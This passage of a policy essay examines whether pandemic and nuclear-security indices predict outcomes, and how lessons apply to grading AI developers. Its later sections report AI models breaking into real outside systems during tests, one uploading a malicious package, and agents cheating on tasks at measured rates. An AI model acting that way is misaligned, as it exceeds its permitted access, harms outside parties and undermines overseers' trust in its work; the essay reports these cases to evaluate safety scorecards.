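Neither the GHS Index nor the JEE had a meaningful relationship with the remaining differences between countries, but trust did. Countries where people trusted one another and their government had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption. If every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in other people, there might have been 40% fewer infections worldwide. The same calculation for trust in government gives 13%. Both figures assume that trust caused the difference, which a comparison of countries cannot establish.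 Low trust often goes with inequality and corruption, so any of the three could be responsible.

A year later another team used IHME's estimates and reached a more favourable conclusion. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of 183 countries with their excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Before the team adjusted for age, the correlation was +0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. With the comparative mortality ratio, which adjusts for age, it was −0.39. After the team also adjusted for income, a score 5 points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

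A correlation of −0.39 means that the scores account for about 15% of the differences between countries, so many exceptions are possible. One was the United States, which had the highest score of all but a higher mortality ratio than 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study.

The disagreement centres on these two studies. Under-reporting and age cannot explain why their results differ, because both teams corrected for them, but the teams tested different outcomes. Bollyky and colleagues tested infections and the risk of dying separately, whereas Ledesma and colleagues tested all excess deaths together, including those of people who could not get treatment for other illnesses. A capacity that slightly reduced both infections and the risk of dying might show up only in total excess deaths. Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for more conditions, including some, such as income, that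 may partly work through preparedness. This could hide a real benefit of preparedness, while Ledesma and colleagues may have credited the index with benefits that came from high-scoring countries' other advantages.

Boyd and colleagues then proposed a further explanation, that islands had obscured the relationship. Many small island states have low scores but had few deaths, because they could close their borders and keep the virus out. In a 2025 study in *BMJ Open*, they analysed 47 islands and 142 other jurisdictions separately. Age-adjusted excess mortality averaged 59 per 100,000 people on the islands and 193 elsewhere.

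On the islands, the scores had no meaningful relationship with deaths. Elsewhere, higher scores went with fewer deaths, even after Boyd and colleagues adjusted for income and corruption. For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score 10 points higher predicted 26.7 fewer deaths per 100,000. For a country with 300, it would predict nearly 60 fewer. The difference grows with the starting death rate because they analysed the cube root of mortality, to stop a few extreme countries from dominating the result.

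The full model, which included income and corruption, explained 48% of the differences among 128 non-island jurisdictions. A preliminary version of the analysis made a simpler comparison using the 2021 scores, and found a correlation of −0.53 outside islands and −0.17 on islands. The island correlation was too weak to distinguish from zero.

The island result exposes a gap in the index as well as in the earlier studies. Border control was probably the most effective measure that many islands took, yet the index gives a higher score to countries that, in earlier outbreaks, had avoided restricting trade and travel or had done so only with regard for international rules. States agreed to those rules, which are meant to stop governments from punishing a country for reporting an outbreak. A standard that most experts accept can still be a poor guide to what will work in a particular emergency.

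### Whether the index adds anything to income

Rich countries can afford laboratories and have better hospitals, housing and sick pay, so they might have higher scores and fewer deaths even if the capacities in the index made no difference. In Goldschmidt's 20 European countries, the correlation with excess mortality up to July 2021 was −0.69 for the index and −0.71 for national income per person, so income predicted deaths about as well as the index did.

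Worldwide, the correlation between index scores and income per person is about 0.45, so income accounts for only about a fifth of the differences in scores. The important question is whether countries with similar incomes but different scores had different results. Ledesma and colleagues tried to answer it in 2023 by including income in their calculation. In 2024 Dieleman, who had worked on the *Lancet* study with Bollyky, replied with several co-authors that such assessments "must properly account for national income". Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues responded within weeks in *Authors' reply to 'assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures'* (2024).

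An extra $1,000 a year means much more in a poor country than in a rich one, so researchers often use the logarithm of income, which treats every doubling as the same step. In March 2026 Boyd wrote in *Flawed data, and hasty Covid-19 conclusions got preparedness wrong* that such transformations can substantially change the results and sometimes remove a false relationship. His team's *BMJ Open* study used the logarithm of income and still found the relationship outside islands.

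The newest independent test is less favourable. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, followed 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship was no longer statistically significant in most years. They concluded that the index works better as a sign of a country's general strength than as a predictor of outcomes among similar countries.

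That conclusion is reasonable but not decisive. Splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves few in each, and scores vary less within a group, so even a real relationship would be hard to detect. Jang and colleagues included only countries with complete monthly death records, which gave them reliable data but excluded most of the poorest countries. Boyd and colleagues could include those countries only by relying on modelled deaths. No study has complete death records for every country, and the disagreement may last until one does.

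The category results support Jang and colleagues' interpretation. In the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues, the risk environment category had a correlation of −0.59 with mortality, compared with −0.21 to −0.34 for the other five categories. It covers government effectiveness, public confidence in government, inequality and similar conditions. Risk environment also had the strongest relationship in Boyd and colleagues' study, and it and early detection were the two categories that mattered in Jang and colleagues' analysis.

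The favourable and unfavourable studies therefore agree more than they appear to. Bollyky and colleagues found that trust and corruption mattered while preparedness scores did not, and the most predictive part of the GHS Index measures much the same things. The American result fits too, since the United States ranked only 30th among the 57 high-income countries for risk environment.

The category for international norms did worst. Boyd and colleagues found that it was the only one of the six with no relationship to deaths in non-island countries, though the 2023 study found a modest one. Countries earn points in this category for actions such as joining agreements, submitting reports and taking part in evaluations. These may be worth encouraging for other reasons, but they seem to be of little use for predicting how many people a country will lose in a pandemic.

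### Choices made after the first results

The 2023 study's own checks give the strongest reason for caution about it. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's estimates of excess deaths with those of WHO or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. Only the risk environment category was still associated with lower mortality. They note that the WHO and *Economist* estimates depend more on reported COVID-19 deaths and may carry over some of the under-reporting.

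That may be right, but models can also err in the opposite direction. Where a country has no reliable death records, IHME has to estimate its deaths from other information, such as conditions in the country and figures from its neighbours. If the model assumes more deaths in countries with weak institutions, those countries will have both low scores and high estimated mortality, whatever really happened there. The infection estimates, which range from 1 per 1,000 people in China to 988 per 1,000 in Afghanistan, show how much the results depend on the models.

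There is also some statistical doubt about the 2023 result. Because Ledesma and colleagues ran 57 tests, they lowered their significance cutoff to 0.0009 to reduce the risk of chance findings. The income-adjusted confidence interval for the overall score excludes zero, but its p-value of 0.0015 is above that cutoff.

Three of the 2023 study's eight authors worked for NTI, which publishes the index, and two for the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, which funds work on global health. The 2024 study on under-reporting also had an NTI author. These affiliations are another concern, but they do not make the findings wrong, and the authors published the checks that weaken their case. The affiliations make work by Boyd and colleagues more valuable, because they are based at a New Zealand consultancy and the University of Otago. However, Boyd had already published a favourable assessment in 2020,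 so he too had a position to defend.

Analysts on all sides knew about the early results before they chose their methods. Boyd's 2026 article concludes from this that researchers should ask what might be wrong with the data or the analysis when a result contradicts well-founded expectations. This is sensible advice, but researchers who check only unwelcome results, and stop once the expected answer appears, will tend to confirm what they already believed.

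This is a practical problem because researchers have many choices. They can use either of two editions of the index and any of three estimates of excess deaths, and can decide whether to adjust for age, whether to adjust for income and whether to separate islands. Those options alone give 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 analyses, before any choice of period or countries. Boyd and colleagues' results changed between versions of their paper. In the preliminary analysis, higher scores outside islands were associated with both fewer deaths and better economic growth during the pandemic. In the published version, which used the 2019 scores and also adjusted for corruption, only the association with deaths remained.

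Some of these choices are more open to suspicion than others. Anyone who knew in early 2020 that COVID-19 killed mainly old people, and that many countries record few of their deaths, could have specified both corrections in advance. The case for separating islands is weaker, because researchers proposed it after seeing how well islands had done. The definition of an island is also debatable. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, a related study by Boyd and others, counts the United Kingdom and Singapore as islands despite their bridges and tunnels, but not South Korea, whose only land border is closed.

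Among non-island countries, those with higher scores probably had somewhat lower mortality after adjusting for age. The early finding that preparation made things worse was almost certainly an error. It is still uncertain whether the health security capacities themselves saved lives or were mostly a sign that a country had more money and a better government.

### The makers' reply

Jessica Bell of NTI answered the early criticism in April 2020, writing that the United States led the world in its score but not in its response. A country can have laboratories and plans that its leaders fail to use. The index's makers also pointed out that the 2019 edition had found no country fully prepared, so first place never meant that the United States was ready. That warning is hard to reconcile with a score of 83.5, which most readers will take as a good mark.

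Rose and colleagues (2021), who included staff of NTI and Economist Impact, examined what the GHS Index had missed by studying excess deaths over the first 500 days of each country's epidemic. According to the GHS Index website, they found that social polarisation, social cohesion and perceived corruption significantly influenced mortality, and that some countries had built up capacities during the pandemic that they lacked at the start. No score from 2019 could have reflected those later capacities.

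Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, defend the GHS Index, the JEE and SPAR (WHO's self-assessment) more generally. They argue that these tools are meant to find gaps and hold governments to their obligations, not to predict deaths. The capacities the tools measure are "necessary but not sufficient" for a good response, which also takes leadership and trust. Countries cannot hold one another accountable for electing good leaders the way they can for building a laboratory.

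The argument about purpose is a good one. A fire inspector who finds a missing extinguisher has done something useful even if inspection results do not predict which buildings burn. But the claim that the capacities are necessary goes too far, since many islands did well without them. There would also be little reason to fill the gaps if the capacities had no effect on deaths, so the gap-finding defence still depends on some link between capacities and results, even if other influences make that link hard to see.

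The index's makers have also been inconsistent about whether it predicts outcomes. When the 2023 study appeared, the GHS Index website presented it as evidence that preparedness was linked to lower mortality. If a negative correlation between scores and mortality counts in favour of the index, a positive or zero correlation has to count against it, at least when the data are sound. Index makers are more credible when they welcome a good result if they said in advance which results would worry them.

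### Testing an AI scorecard

Anyone who scores AI developers can avoid many of these disputes by publishing a plan for the test before the outcomes are known. The table lists the main decisions, with an example of what the plan might contain.

| Decision | How the COVID-19 studies differed | What an AI scorer could write down in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Reported deaths, excess deaths, infections or case fatality | Serious incidents of a defined kind |
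| Source | IHME, WHO or *The Economist* | Incidents that outsiders found, with company reports shown separately |
| Period | From the first 100 days to five years | The 18 months after the grades come out |
| Adjustments | Age, income, islands and many others | Number of users and capability of the models |
| Expected result | Positive, zero and negative correlations all appeared | Fewer incidents per user at companies with better grades, and a stated result that would count as failure |

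The choice of source for incident data matters most, because AI companies differ in how well they detect and report incidents, just as countries differ in how well they record deaths. A developer that monitors its models closely and publishes what it finds may have more recorded incidents than a careless rival. If a scorer counted only what companies disclose, companies with good grades could have more incidents on record, and critics would conclude that the scorecard was worthless. Laws such as California's SB 53 will reduce this bias only if companies notice incidents equally well. It would be better to have the same outside team run the same tests on every company's models.

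The number of users plays a similar role to age. A model that a hundred million people use every day will produce more total harm than one few people have heard of, even if each conversation is safer. The scorer should also compare the grades with a simple predictor, as Goldschmidt did with income. If a company's revenue or the size of its safety staff predicts incidents as well as its grade does, collecting 37 indicators has added little predictive value.

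The outcomes also have to be separate from the evidence behind the grades. Economist Impact researched the 2021 edition of the GHS Index during the pandemic, so those scores could reflect what governments had already done about COVID-19. For this reason, Boyd and colleagues used the 2019 scores in their published study. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) includes serious incidents in its domain for current harms, so a test of its grades should either use only incidents that happened after FLI stopped collecting evidence or leave that domain out of the score.

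The test would still be weak with only nine companies. A correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance, so a scorer could not confirm a relationship like the −0.39 that Ledesma and colleagues found among 183 countries. Several editions of the scorecard would help somewhat, although they would cover the same companies. A scorer can still publish the planned comparison and report the result, whatever it is. Analysts could add other comparisons afterwards if they label them as ideas to test on the next edition.

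## Checking the score when disasters are rare: nuclear security and AI

COVID-19 reached almost every country in the GHS Index, so researchers could soon compare scores with deaths. The nuclear index has had no such test. A theft of bomb material would probably happen in only one country, so it would give researchers only one case.

A long period without a disaster is also weak evidence. Suppose each of the 22 countries with weapons-usable material had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of having enough stolen to make a bomb. The chance of no such theft in the 14 years since the first edition would be 0.999 to the power of 22 × 14, or about 73%. If the risk were twice as high, the chance would still be 54%. Fourteen years without a disaster would be unsurprising in either case, and is no evidence of which countries are safer.

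A scorer can still check whether separate teams reach the same scores, whether the scores agree with other measures, and whether countries with low scores have more small failures.

### Agreement between scorers

If two teams score the same countries from the same evidence and get different answers, either a team has made mistakes or the questions are ambiguous. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that would occur by chance:

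kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two teams answer 100 yes-or-no questions and agree on 90. If each team answers yes 80% of the time, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions by chance. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance agreement matters most for questions that nearly every country passes.

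The teams also have to work separately. Economist Impact says the analysts who rate political stability and corruption can see other countries' scores at any time, and the Economist Intelligence Unit audits all the scores once a year. This makes the ratings more consistent, but analysts who adjust their scores to match one another's cannot independently confirm each other's ratings.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) already has several reviewers for its AI scorecard, so it could publish the range of their grades in each domain without naming anyone. Readers could then tell a C that every reviewer chose from a C that averages an A and an F, which is much less reliable.

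### What the nuclear scores correlate with

Economist Impact compared the 2023 theft scores of the 22 countries with three other measures. The last column is the squared correlation, the share of the variation in scores that each measure accounts for.

| Measure | What it covers | Correlation | Share of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory quality (World Bank) | How well people think a government makes and carries out sound rules | 0.89 | 79% |
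| Peacefulness (2022 Global Peace Index) | Conflict, safety in society and militarisation | 0.87 | 76% |
| Income per head | Economic output per person, in US dollars | 0.76 | 58% |

A valid index could well produce these results. Governments that write good rules in general probably write good rules for nuclear sites, peaceful countries have fewer armed groups, and rich countries can pay for guards and sensors. But an index that mostly measured good government rather than nuclear security would also produce them. The correlations make it unlikely that the scores are random, but they don't show which explanation is right. A correlation of 1 with regulatory quality would count against the NTI index, because its 74 subindicators would add no information to the World Bank's figures.

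Some of the overlap is by design. The risk environment category has 16% of the weight and includes ratings of corruption, the quality of the bureaucracy, armed conflict and social unrest, so a country earns part of its nuclear score for being well governed and peaceful.

For a rough estimate, suppose the risk environment scores matched the World Bank's measure exactly, the other four categories had no relationship with it, and both parts of the index varied equally between countries. The overall score would then have a correlation of 0.16 ÷ √(0.16² + 0.84²) = 0.19 with regulatory quality. The built-in overlap is therefore far too small to explain the correlation of 0.89. If both parts vary equally, the other four categories must themselves have a correlation of about 0.85 with regulatory quality. NTI could replace this estimate with an exact figure by publishing the correlations without the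 risk environment category.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2012 scores allow a more direct check. For the 32 countries that then held weapons-usable material, the correlation between security measures and societal factors (the old name for risk environment) is about 0.48. Russia scored 85 for security measures but only 30 for societal factors, and Kazakhstan scored 79 and 34. Sweden (65 and 98) and Japan (60 and 89) showed the reverse pattern.

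So in 2012 the security category measured more than good government. The countries and questions have changed since then, and the link between the category and good government may be closer now. The check also doesn't show whether the extra information is about sites or only about laws.

### The objections from New Delhi

The first edition's report already noted the link with wealth, in a section headed "Wealthy and Democratic States Score Higher". Critics at the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (IDSA), a research institute in New Delhi, saw this as a sign of a divide between North and South. Two IDSA researchers, Sastry and Nayan, published *How Accurate is the NTI Nuclear Materials Security Index?* within two weeks of the index, and NTI replied three days later. In April, Sastry and Nayan (2012) answered NTI at length in *The Problems with the NTI Ranking on Nuclear Security*.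 The table gives that paper's main objections, with NTI's replies as the paper reports them.

| Objection | NTI's reply |
|---|---|
| The one-kilogram threshold is arbitrary, because a credible weapon needs at least 5 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium | The threshold comes from a document of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| The index ignores radioactive sources, which terrorists could use in a "dirty bomb" | These need a substantially different set of security requirements |
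| Countries gain points by joining Western-led initiatives as well as treaties | Treaties count twice as much as voluntary initiatives |
| Countries gain a point for contributing to the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS) | NTI helped to found WINS and believes in its mission |
| Corruption is hard to measure, and nuclear establishments in developing countries are insulated from the rest of government | After long discussion, NTI chose the Economist Intelligence Unit's established ratings |

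The objection about WINS is the strongest. NTI helped to found WINS, so its belief in the organisation gives others no reason to treat support for it as evidence of security. The effect was limited, because countries could earn at most five points from eight voluntary commitments and so could skip WINS without losing credit. But NTI could easily have avoided the conflict of interest, and the 2023 edition still included the question.

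NTI has the better argument on treaties. Sastry and Nayan warn that a country could ignore the treaties, join the Western-led initiatives and score higher. But treaties count double, so a country that joined every initiative and no treaty would get only half as many points as one that did the opposite. Because the score is an average, joining initiatives can still make up for some of the points lost by not joining treaties.

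Sastry and Nayan also object that the index marks countries down for having many sites, even if a government expands its security as it builds. The objection is fair in principle, but it does not explain India's rank. IDSA compared India with Austria and attributed India's lower place to the size of its stockpile and number of sites. In the category for quantities and sites, India scored 20 and Austria 85. Since the category had 15% of the weight, that gap accounts for only about 10 of the 36 points between India's overall score of 49 and Austria's 85. With full marks in the category, India would have scored about 61 and moved from 28th to 25th out of 32.

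They also misunderstood the scoring when they questioned why researchers rated corruption from 0 to 4 but the presence of groups seeking nuclear material only from 0 to 2. These were separate indicators, and the researchers converted each to a scale of 0 to 100, so the longer scale gave corruption no extra weight. The critics' more serious point is that a national corruption rating could mislead if a country insulates its nuclear staff from the pressures on other officials. Testing that would require evidence from the nuclear sites themselves.

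India had not answered NTI's request to review its data. Sastry and Nayan argue that missing data does not mean security is lacking, and that NTI should have put such countries in a separate group instead of ranking them. This would have been more accurate, but it would also have let governments with weak rules avoid a low rank.

NTI also defended its method by citing the Economist Intelligence Unit's global reputation and the independent panel of experts. Sastry and Nayan rightly answer that a "brand name" cannot settle a question about method. A reputation for careful research is some reason to expect accurate data, but accurate data can still be a poor measure of security.

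Kulkarni, Iyer-Mitra and colleagues (2012) give an example of this problem in their review of the index for another New Delhi institute, the Institute of Peace and Conflict Studies. They object that Pakistan scored 100 for having an independent nuclear regulator while India scored 0. They doubt that any regulator can be independent in a country where the army controls security policy. But they acknowledge that asking researchers to judge how independent a regulator really is would make the scores more arbitrary.

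### The break-in at Y-12

The first edition gave the United States 78 points overall, which tied it for 13th place. The country's large stock of nuclear material lowered its score. It scored 100 for security and control measures, as did Australia, Hungary and the United Kingdom, and received full marks for both on-site protection and response capabilities.

Six months later, early on 28 July 2012, three people broke into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee. They cut through three fences and reached the outer wall of the building that stores highly enriched uranium (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12*, 2012). The site planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and was reputed to be one of the most secure in the country.

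The alarms worked, but the guards responded badly. One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another pointed a camera at the area but didn't notice the intruders in the picture. Guards who heard the intruders hammering on the wall assumed they were maintenance workers. The first officer to arrive stayed in the car answering a phone call, and later told investigators he had noticed the intruders only when they walked up and surrendered.

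Several of these failures broke existing rules. Guards were supposed to check alarms with fixed cameras, partly because an intruder can watch a movable camera and avoid it. The Department of Energy also required staff to start repairing critical equipment within 24 hours. But Y-12 classed its cameras as "security significant" instead of critical, so repairs could wait, and a fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. A similar site in Texas classed its cameras as critical.

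The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Y-12, also set no deadline in its policy even for critical repairs. A question about whether a country requires physical protection would not reveal such a small gap in the rules.

Officials much closer to the site than NTI had also misjudged it. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, they rated its security highly based on quarterly reports, which drew on the contractors' self-assessments. Managers received a daily list of broken equipment, but no one assessed the combined effect of the failures. A review in May 2012 had found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarm system.

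After the break-in, an inspector found a copy of the next day's test for the guards in a guard's patrol vehicle, according to a follow-up report by the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General. Officials suspended the tests until they had rewritten the questions.

NTI assumes only that good rules make good security more likely, so a single break-in cannot refute that assumption, though it can be evidence against it. Suppose a country with strict rules has a 2% chance each year of an intrusion like this if rules help, and every country has a 5% chance if rules make no difference. An intrusion in a strict country is then 2.5 times as likely if rules make no difference. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability that rules make no difference at 71%.

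Even that probably overstates the case. The United States has many sites where security can fail, and its government published a frank report. A similar break-in in a more secretive country might never become public. Y-12 is also famous because its performance fell so far short of its reputation, so it does not fairly represent sites in countries with strict rules.

The case shows that a country can score 100 for security measures while a key site has broken cameras and inattentive guards. NTI had warned readers that it did not assess individual sites, but the name "security and control measures" suggests that the score covers more than a country's rules. A name such as "security requirements" would be more accurate.

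### Thefts and losses of nuclear material

Smaller failures are more common than disasters, but still rare. *Nuclear Security* (2023), from the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, cites IAEA records of 16 thefts or losses of highly enriched uranium or plutonium worldwide between January 1993 and December 2013. Spread across the 32 countries in the first index, that is an average of half a case each over 21 years, so many countries would have none, however good or bad their security was.

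The records may also miss the worst cases. Kulkarni and colleagues mention a remark by Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the IAEA, that no one had reported recovered material missing before it was found, and that material countries did report missing seldom turned up. They suggest that NTI build a database of such cases to test how transparency relates to security.

This check would be useful if researchers handled it carefully. Counting reported losses could make a country with good accounts of its nuclear material look worse than one with poor accounts, which may not know that any is missing. Material that police recover and scientists trace to its source is a better measure, because it does not depend on the country's own accounts.

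### Incidents at AI developers

AI developers have more small failures to study than nuclear sites do. The table lists several kinds that could serve as outcomes.

| Failure | Who is likely to find it | What could distort a count |
|---|---|---|
| A model enters real outside systems during a test | The developer | Developers that run more tests and read the logs find more cases |
| A user comes to serious harm after talking to a chatbot | Families, journalists and courts | Popular products attract more cases, and a lawsuit is only an allegation |
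| Criminals use a model for fraud or hacking | The developer or the police | Companies that publish reports on misuse have more cases on record |
| A model cheats on a task | Outside testers | The results depend on which tasks and models they choose |

The Future of Life Institute already collects some of this evidence. In 2026 it added an indicator that covers both a company's record of serious incidents and its response to them. That combination suits a grade, but anyone testing the grades would need to separate the two, because a company may have many incidents and handle them well.

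Several suitable incidents became public after FLI finished collecting evidence in June. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) discusses four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what their developers intended.

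Meta and Google had similar failures. CNN reported Meta's in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google's model had entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

Ranking developers by these disclosures would be a mistake. Anthropic, which has FLI's best grade, would come out badly, while a company that never checked its logs would have a clean record. The number of incidents on record depends on three things:

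recorded incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share disclosed

Suppose a careful company has 10 intrusions, notices 9 and discloses all 9, while a careless one has 40, notices 10 and discloses 4. The careless company has four times as many intrusions but discloses fewer than half as many. Recorded COVID-19 deaths had the same problem because they also depended on detection and reporting.

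Incident counts also depend on how capable a developer's models are. A model has to be good at hacking to break into a company, so a developer with weak models may have no incidents even if its tests are badly set up. A scorer could ask every developer how many tests it ran with hacking tools, how many of those it checked afterwards, and what it found, then compare companies with similar models and checks. The scorer should give credit for disclosure under information sharing, so that a company does not lose more by reporting an incident than by hiding it.

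### Comparing FLI's grades with cheating rates

Tests by an outside group avoid most of the reporting problem because the companies do not decide what to look for or what to publish. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. The table shows some of its results beside the Future of Life Institute's July scores.

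| Company | FLI score | Model tested | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

If Gemini 4 Neon represents Google, the correlation between grades and cheating rates is −0.96. The three companies with higher grades have low cheating rates, and xAI has a high one. With only four companies, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.95 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance, so this one barely passes. It also depends heavily on xAI, without which it weakens to −0.46.

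The order of the companies is even weaker evidence. FLI's ranking and the cheating rates differ on only one pair of companies: FLI ranks Anthropic above OpenAI, but OpenAI's model cheated less. Four companies can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of those match FLI's ranking at least this well, so a random order would do so one time in six.

With Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, the correlation falls to −0.64, well short of 0.95, and Google's model cheats more than xAI's. A grade for a whole company cannot capture the gap of 54.8 percentage points between the two Google models, which is slightly larger than the 50.1-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7.

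Cheating on tasks is also only a small part of what FLI grades. A company can protect whistleblowers and publish a sound safety framework while one of its models still takes forbidden shortcuts. Neither a weak nor a strong correlation would therefore show whether FLI's governance grades are right.

A better test would cover all nine companies, and the scorer would choose the models before anyone sees the results. The scorer could test each company's most widely used model, which affects the most people, and report results for its most capable model separately. Publishing the results for every model tested would also show readers whether a company's good result depends on which model the scorer picked.

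## How governments responded to their scores and manipulated them

Governments read their scores, and what they do in response affects whether later scores still mean the same thing. Their responses fall into five groups:

- rejection: the government disputes the index and its method;
- selective use: it quotes the flattering part of a result and leaves out the rest;
- reform: it makes a real improvement that also raises its score;
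- cheap compliance: it does whatever earns points at the lowest cost, whether or not anything improves;
- manipulation: someone alters the evidence or the calculation to get a better result.

Reform and cheap compliance are often hard to tell apart, because the difference depends on motives and results that outsiders rarely see.

### India's answer to parliament

In May 2012 a member of India's parliament asked why NTI had ranked the country 28th of 32 for the security of its nuclear material. V. Narayanasamy, a minister of state, replied for the government that the index rested on a "faulty methodology" and somewhat unreliable information, and that NTI tended to equate security with transparency (Government of India, *Security of Nuclear Materials*, 2012).

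The complaint about transparency is partly justified. Economist Impact deliberately gives low scores to governments that publish nothing, but nuclear-armed states can have good reasons for secrecy. The Indian analyst Chari (2014) writes in *Nuclear Materials Security* that a country with only a few nuclear sites may fear that an enemy would use a published list to destroy them in a first strike.

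But the complaint does not apply to NTI's other criticisms. NTI also wanted India to make its nuclear regulator truly independent and to improve its rules for material in transit, and India could do both without revealing where it keeps its plutonium. Its government had introduced a bill for an independent regulator in 2011, before the first index came out. That bill lapsed, and a new version was still pending in 2016, according to South Asian Voices (2016), a website on the region's security.

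Narayanasamy then defended India's record by citing the nuclear security treaties it had joined and a $1 million contribution to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund, which are the kinds of evidence NTI uses. In the 2014 edition, India rose one point to 41 out of 100, and NTI attributed the rise to India's first contribution to the fund (Deccan Herald, 2014). China gained a point in the same way. India's rise is measured from a recalculated 2012 score of 40, not the 49 that NTI originally published.

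The evidence does not prove that India pledged the money to gain a point. India announced it in March 2012 at a summit of world leaders in Seoul, which gave it a reason to make a pledge whether or not NTI was scoring countries. A government that cared mainly about its score would have started by setting up an independent regulator, worth up to 7.8 points under the 2023 weights, or by checking its draft scores, which would have taken almost no effort. In 2014, 17 of the 25 governments with weapons-usable material checked their draft scores, but India did not.

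The episode does show a weakness in the indicator, since a country can earn the point without changing anything at its own nuclear sites. India's two-point rise in 2016 similarly came from assistance activities with the United States and from ratifying an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access, according to South Asian Voices.

Indian opinion was divided over the government's position. South Asian Voices describes a widespread view of the index as an "anti-India" document, and argues that the rankings and press coverage make countries defensive. Chari thought charges of partisanship went too far, because NTI invites governments to correct its data. He called India's silence during the 2014 check unfortunate.

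### Quoting the good part

In the same edition, NTI called Pakistan the most improved of the nine nuclear-armed states. The headline of an article by Ahmed (2014), in *2014 report*, put that label first and added "India not so". Pakistan had gained three points, mainly for new regulations on protecting nuclear sites, but still ranked 22nd of 25, with 46 points. Ahmed's article reported the rank and NTI's warnings about corruption and armed groups, but its headline left them out.

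"Most improved" describes a change, and a country that starts near the bottom has more room to improve. Chari objected that the label did not account for Pakistan's past transfers of nuclear technology to other states, including North Korea. Those transfers are a good reason to distrust Pakistan's assurances, but they do not show that the label was wrong, because NTI was comparing Pakistan's rules in 2014 with its rules in 2012.

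In 2020 NTI again named Pakistan the most improved country and ranked it 19th, one place above India. Dawn's *Experts cautious on NTI's report about nuclear security* describes an online seminar that an Islamabad institute held soon afterwards. Zamir Akram, a former ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, said Pakistan should welcome the findings but not let the index become the benchmark for its performance. He feared that if Pakistan endorsed the index, other countries could use it to press for an end to the production of weapons material, or to demand "intrusive" details about security. Two other speakers advised against treating the index as an official standard.

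Akram saw that a government that quotes a good score will find it harder to dismiss a bad one later, which is the main drawback of using scores selectively. He also thought NTI had scored India too generously on political stability and governance. Chari, writing from India, had earlier complained that Pakistan's 2014 result was too generous.

The best-known case of selective use involves the GHS Index. On 26 February 2020, when the United States had few known COVID-19 cases, President Donald Trump showed reporters a list of the countries best prepared for an epidemic. "We're rated number one for being prepared," he said, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Trump, Vice President Pence* (2020). He called the ranking a Johns Hopkins study and read out the top ten. When a reporter later asked whether he agreed with government health experts that the virus would inevitably spread,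 Trump replied that it might, but that the country was totally prepared whatever happened, and added, "You see that from the study."

PolitiFact's *Fact-checking President Donald Trump* found that Trump had cited the ranking accurately, but noted that the same study had concluded no country was fully prepared. NTI and its partners had published that warning, but a list of ten countries is easy to copy without it. A scorer can make the warning harder to leave out by putting it inside the list, for example as a line marking the score that would count as fully prepared, with every country below it.

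### Countries that gave up their material

The most valuable response to the nuclear index would be for countries to get rid of their nuclear material, which would leave nothing to steal. Economist Impact lists ten countries that removed all or most of theirs between the 2012 and 2018 editions.

| Between editions | Countries that removed all or most of their material | Countries still in the main theft ranking |
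|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | Austria, Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine, Vietnam | 25 |
| 2014 and 2016 | Uzbekistan | 24 |
| 2016 and 2018 | Argentina, Poland | 22 |
| 2018 and 2023 | No net change | 22 |

Economist Impact says that an index can spur countries to do better, especially relative to one another. These removals are real reforms, but the index probably caused few of them. Seven of the ten came within two years of the first edition. Moving highly enriched uranium out of a country takes long preparation, so some of those seven were probably under way before NTI published any scores. Before the first index, President Barack Obama had also promised an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years.

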